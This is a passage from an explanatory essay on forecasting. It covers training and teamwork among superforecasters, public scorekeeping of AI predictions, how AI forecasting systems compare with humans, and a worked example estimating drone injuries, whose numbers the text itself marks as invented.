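Hinton could judge how quickly software would learn to read scans, but his forecast about radiologists also depended on how they spent their week and how many scans doctors would order. If he had asked a radiologist and a health economist about these, they could have told him whether his assumptions were false.

Someone still has to combine the specialists' answers. If software makes scans cheap, doctors may order more of them, so the economist needs the computer scientist's answer before she gives her own. A generalist with practice in probability may combine the answers better than any of the specialists.

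Rodney Brooks used a simpler remedy when he made his public forecasts on 1 January 2018. He left out a prediction about bitcoin because he knew nothing about how cryptocurrencies are priced. Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that bitcoin had just traded above $14,000, which seemed insane to him, and that he almost predicted when it would fall to $200. He reasoned that if the current price made no sense to him, a future price might not either.

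Pairing specialists with generalists has a disappointing record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and experts argued for eight weeks. They came to understand each other's reasons but hardly changed their estimates. Pairing therefore seems more promising when one person knows a fact that the other doesn't than when both know the facts and disagree about what they imply.

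### Training, teamwork and the median

In the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's entry in the IARPA tournament, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training taught volunteers to look for comparable cases, average several estimates and examine their mistakes. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of the tournament. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

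A 10% improvement lowers a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. A well-calibrated forecaster would improve about as much if the outcomes she considered more likely happened 76% of the time instead of 72%. That is a very good result for an hour of training, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained people were simply better already. But the questions were about politics and economics over months, so the trials provide no direct evidence about forecasts of new technologies or forecasts over decades.

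Taking the median of a group's forecasts takes even less effort, and in the 2022 tournament it improved accuracy considerably. The median helps because some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't remove an error they all share. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from a common source, such as the same misleading news report, averaging even a million people's forecasts removes only half of the squared error.

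A forecast should also beat a simple rule to justify the effort of making it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a survey in which 421 people predicted, at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, what AI would do by the end of 2025. Most of those with a background in AI were early in their careers, and three-quarters of all respondents saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad effects.

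| | When people forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

A rule that predicted no change would have missed the Cybench score by 47 points, while the forecasters missed it by 20. On public concern, the same rule would have missed by less than 0.2 points, while the forecasters missed by almost 1.4. They expected much more alarm than there was, which is the opposite of sleepwalk bias, though this is only one question. A rule that extends past trends can fail too, as it did for revenue. Many people multiplied revenue by two or three, in line with its growth in earlier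 years. Even from a corrected starting point of $6.4 billion, that gives at most $19.2 billion, which was too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

One of the survey's questions, whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, was never resolved because the company removed that category from its framework in April. A question that depends on one organization's definitions can become impossible to answer if the organization changes them.

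### Keeping score in public

People forget what they used to expect, which makes it hard to learn from mistakes. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), computer scientist Nicholas Carlini gives this as a reason to write forecasts down. He asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for quantities he asked for a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) could tell that readers' forecast ranges were too narrow before any answer was known. For one question, readers estimated what share of the human participants in a programming contest the best AI would beat. No single answer fell within more than half of their ranges, so at least half of the readers would be wrong whatever happened. Anyone unsure could have answered "0% to 100%". A well-calibrated group might still do this badly on one question if the same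 surprise caught everyone out, but Carlini found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected a great deal of AI and among those who expected nothing.

Brooks has scored his 2018 predictions every January and promises to continue until 2050. He leaves the original wording in place and adds what happened. In 2026 he judged that he had been a little too optimistic about the pace of technology, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He also lists what he missed, such as the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 in the eight years before his predictions to more than 500 in the next eight.

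Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they count as correct even if it never happens. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he calls his dates for people living on Mars "wildly optimistic" and still expects to mark them as not wrong in the 2030s. In the same post, he settled seven predictions before their dates had passed. Six were "no earlier than" predictions, and he scored all six in his own favour. Those scores look fairly safe. For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and the leading company planned to be in ten by the end of 2026. But he gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether he was well calibrated, and he has the same conflict of interest as Kurzweil because he judges his own predictions.

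He sometimes changes a definition as well. He decided to count taxis that get help from remote operators, which made his forecast easier to prove wrong. He also uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that resemble what he said would take longer but fall short of what companies promised. Both choices are reasonable, but they would be more credible if an independent judge had made them.

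Other public reviews differ on whether forecasts are too high or too low. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter whose writer took part in the 2025 survey, reported forecasts that were somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue. The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it graded had overestimated what AI could do by 2025. It also warned that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most progress. The forecasts from the 421 survey respondents, who all answered the same questions, are better evidence than a collection of striking claims, and they erred in both directions.

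### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. The test includes "dataset questions", which a computer generates from series of figures such as share prices, and "market questions", which come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system came from the company Cassi AI. The system searches for news, makes forecasts with several language models and combines them. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

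The claim that these systems are as accurate as superforecasters rests on tests that found no statistically significant difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are compatible with equal skill and also with a modest difference in either direction.

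Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024 and has estimated statistically how they would have done since. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, though they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. The objection is strong because the institute itself warns that its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

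Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market data. Superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 cut, they gave it a probability of 100%, while market prices implied one in the low 90s. However, forecasting 100% instead of 93% improves a Brier score by only 0.005 if the forecast is right, and gives the worst possible score if it is wrong.

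Results from the forecasting website Metaculus are mixed on whether AI systems can match human forecasters. Its professional forecasters beat teams of AI systems in every quarterly contest, as Good Judgment notes, but the last of those contests covered the second quarter of 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates scores for July 2026 of about 31 points for the best AI systems and 36 for the professionals, after extending the trend and allowing for the extra tools that specialist companies add. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions, people took the top two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. The same system was 40th partway through the summer Cup. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, so luck plays a large part in a single Cup.

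On this evidence, the best AI systems are probably close to a good superforecaster working alone on short-range questions. Nobody has shown that they match a team of superforecasters who discuss and update their forecasts. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It will replace the two-year-old baseline, but it will compare AI with such a team only if the superforecasters can work together. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will never be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be.

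AI forecasts are already much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast of how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040. Five minutes later, a system from FutureSearch estimated 7%, after dividing the question into the biology, the time needed for trials and approval, people's willingness to use the treatments, and the difficulty of measuring the result. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the three forecasts were based on much of the same evidence and could all be wrong for the same reason.

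### Whether the skill carries over to new risks

Nobody can score forecasts for 2040 yet, so whether to trust short-range forecasters about distant dangers depends on whether their skill carries over. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that better forecasting methods may improve forecasts only for the next one to five years. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of extinction risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so their scores could not settle which group was right about when it would arrive.

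The survey also suggests that skill may not carry over from one type of question to another, even within a year. The respondents did fairly well on test scores, where they had trends to extend, and worse on revenue and public opinion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", and it did. One miss at 30% is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Epoch AI read the respondents' reasons and found that many had not expected AI to give useful help to beginners, a premise that a forecaster needs domain knowledge to check.

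Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked the AI systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, checked by monitoring data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He rejected the answers because the question was unlike those on which the systems had been tested, and admitted that this looked bad, since he wants such a treaty. His reason is sound, but it would have applied equally if the systems had given a 40% chance. Forecasters could apply it more fairly by deciding which questions are too unusual before seeing the answers.

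A forecaster's good record on elections is weak evidence that her forecasts about a new weapon or a superintelligent machine will be accurate. Consistency checks still work for such forecasts because they depend on arithmetic, not on past cases. If she gives contradictory probabilities, at least one of them is wrong, whether the subject is drones or extinction.

### One forecast rewritten

One example is the claim "Delivery drones will injure 100 people a year within five years." As in the earlier example, drones now make 1 million flights and injure 10 people a year. All of the numbers are invented.

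The forecaster first rewords the claim as a question, asking how likely it is that delivery drones will injure more than 100 people on the ground in the fifth year from now, according to the aviation regulator. She then calculates two simple baselines for that year, which are 10 injuries if nothing changes and 100 if flights grow tenfold at today's injury rate. The original claim gave the second figure without stating those assumptions.

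To test the trend in drone flights, the forecaster imagines that the largest online retailer had not subsidized drone deliveries over the past three years. Flights would barely have grown, so the trend depends on a subsidy that one company could end. She asks a retail analyst how long the subsidy is likely to last, a safety engineer whether drones are becoming safer, and a specialist in aviation law how lawmakers would respond to a death. She then writes a short scenario and notices that the engineer had assumed the rules on where drones may fly would not change.

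The possible death and the possible ban have the probabilities from the start of this section. Together they give four futures.

| Future | Probability | Chance of more than 100 injuries | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, then a ban | 24% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Death, no ban | 6% | 60% | 3.6% |
| No death, but a ban | 26% | 5% | 1.3% |
| No death, no ban | 44% | 25% | 11.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 18.3% |

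Her all-things-considered forecast is about 18%. She asks four colleagues to make their own estimates before they see hers, and they answer 8%, 15%, 21% and 40%. The median of the five is still 18%, but she asks the colleague who said 40% for his reasons in case he knows something the others don't.

Lawmakers will want to know what a ban would achieve. In the futures with a ban, the chance of more than 100 injuries is (2.4 + 1.3)/50, or 7%, and in the futures without one it is 29%. That comparison understates the effect, because lawmakers are more likely to pass a ban after a death, when drones have already proved dangerous. To correct for this, she keeps the chance of a death at 30% in both cases:

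with a ban: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 5% = 6.5%

without a ban: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 25% = 35.5%.

The forecaster publishes this: "There is an 18% chance that delivery drones will injure more than 100 people in the fifth year from now. If lawmakers ban flights over houses, regardless of what else happens, the chance is about 7%. If they never do, it is about 36%." She includes her table and the date on which the regulator's count will settle the question. If the forecast makes lawmakers more likely to pass the ban, the 18% will be too high, but the other two figures will still hold.
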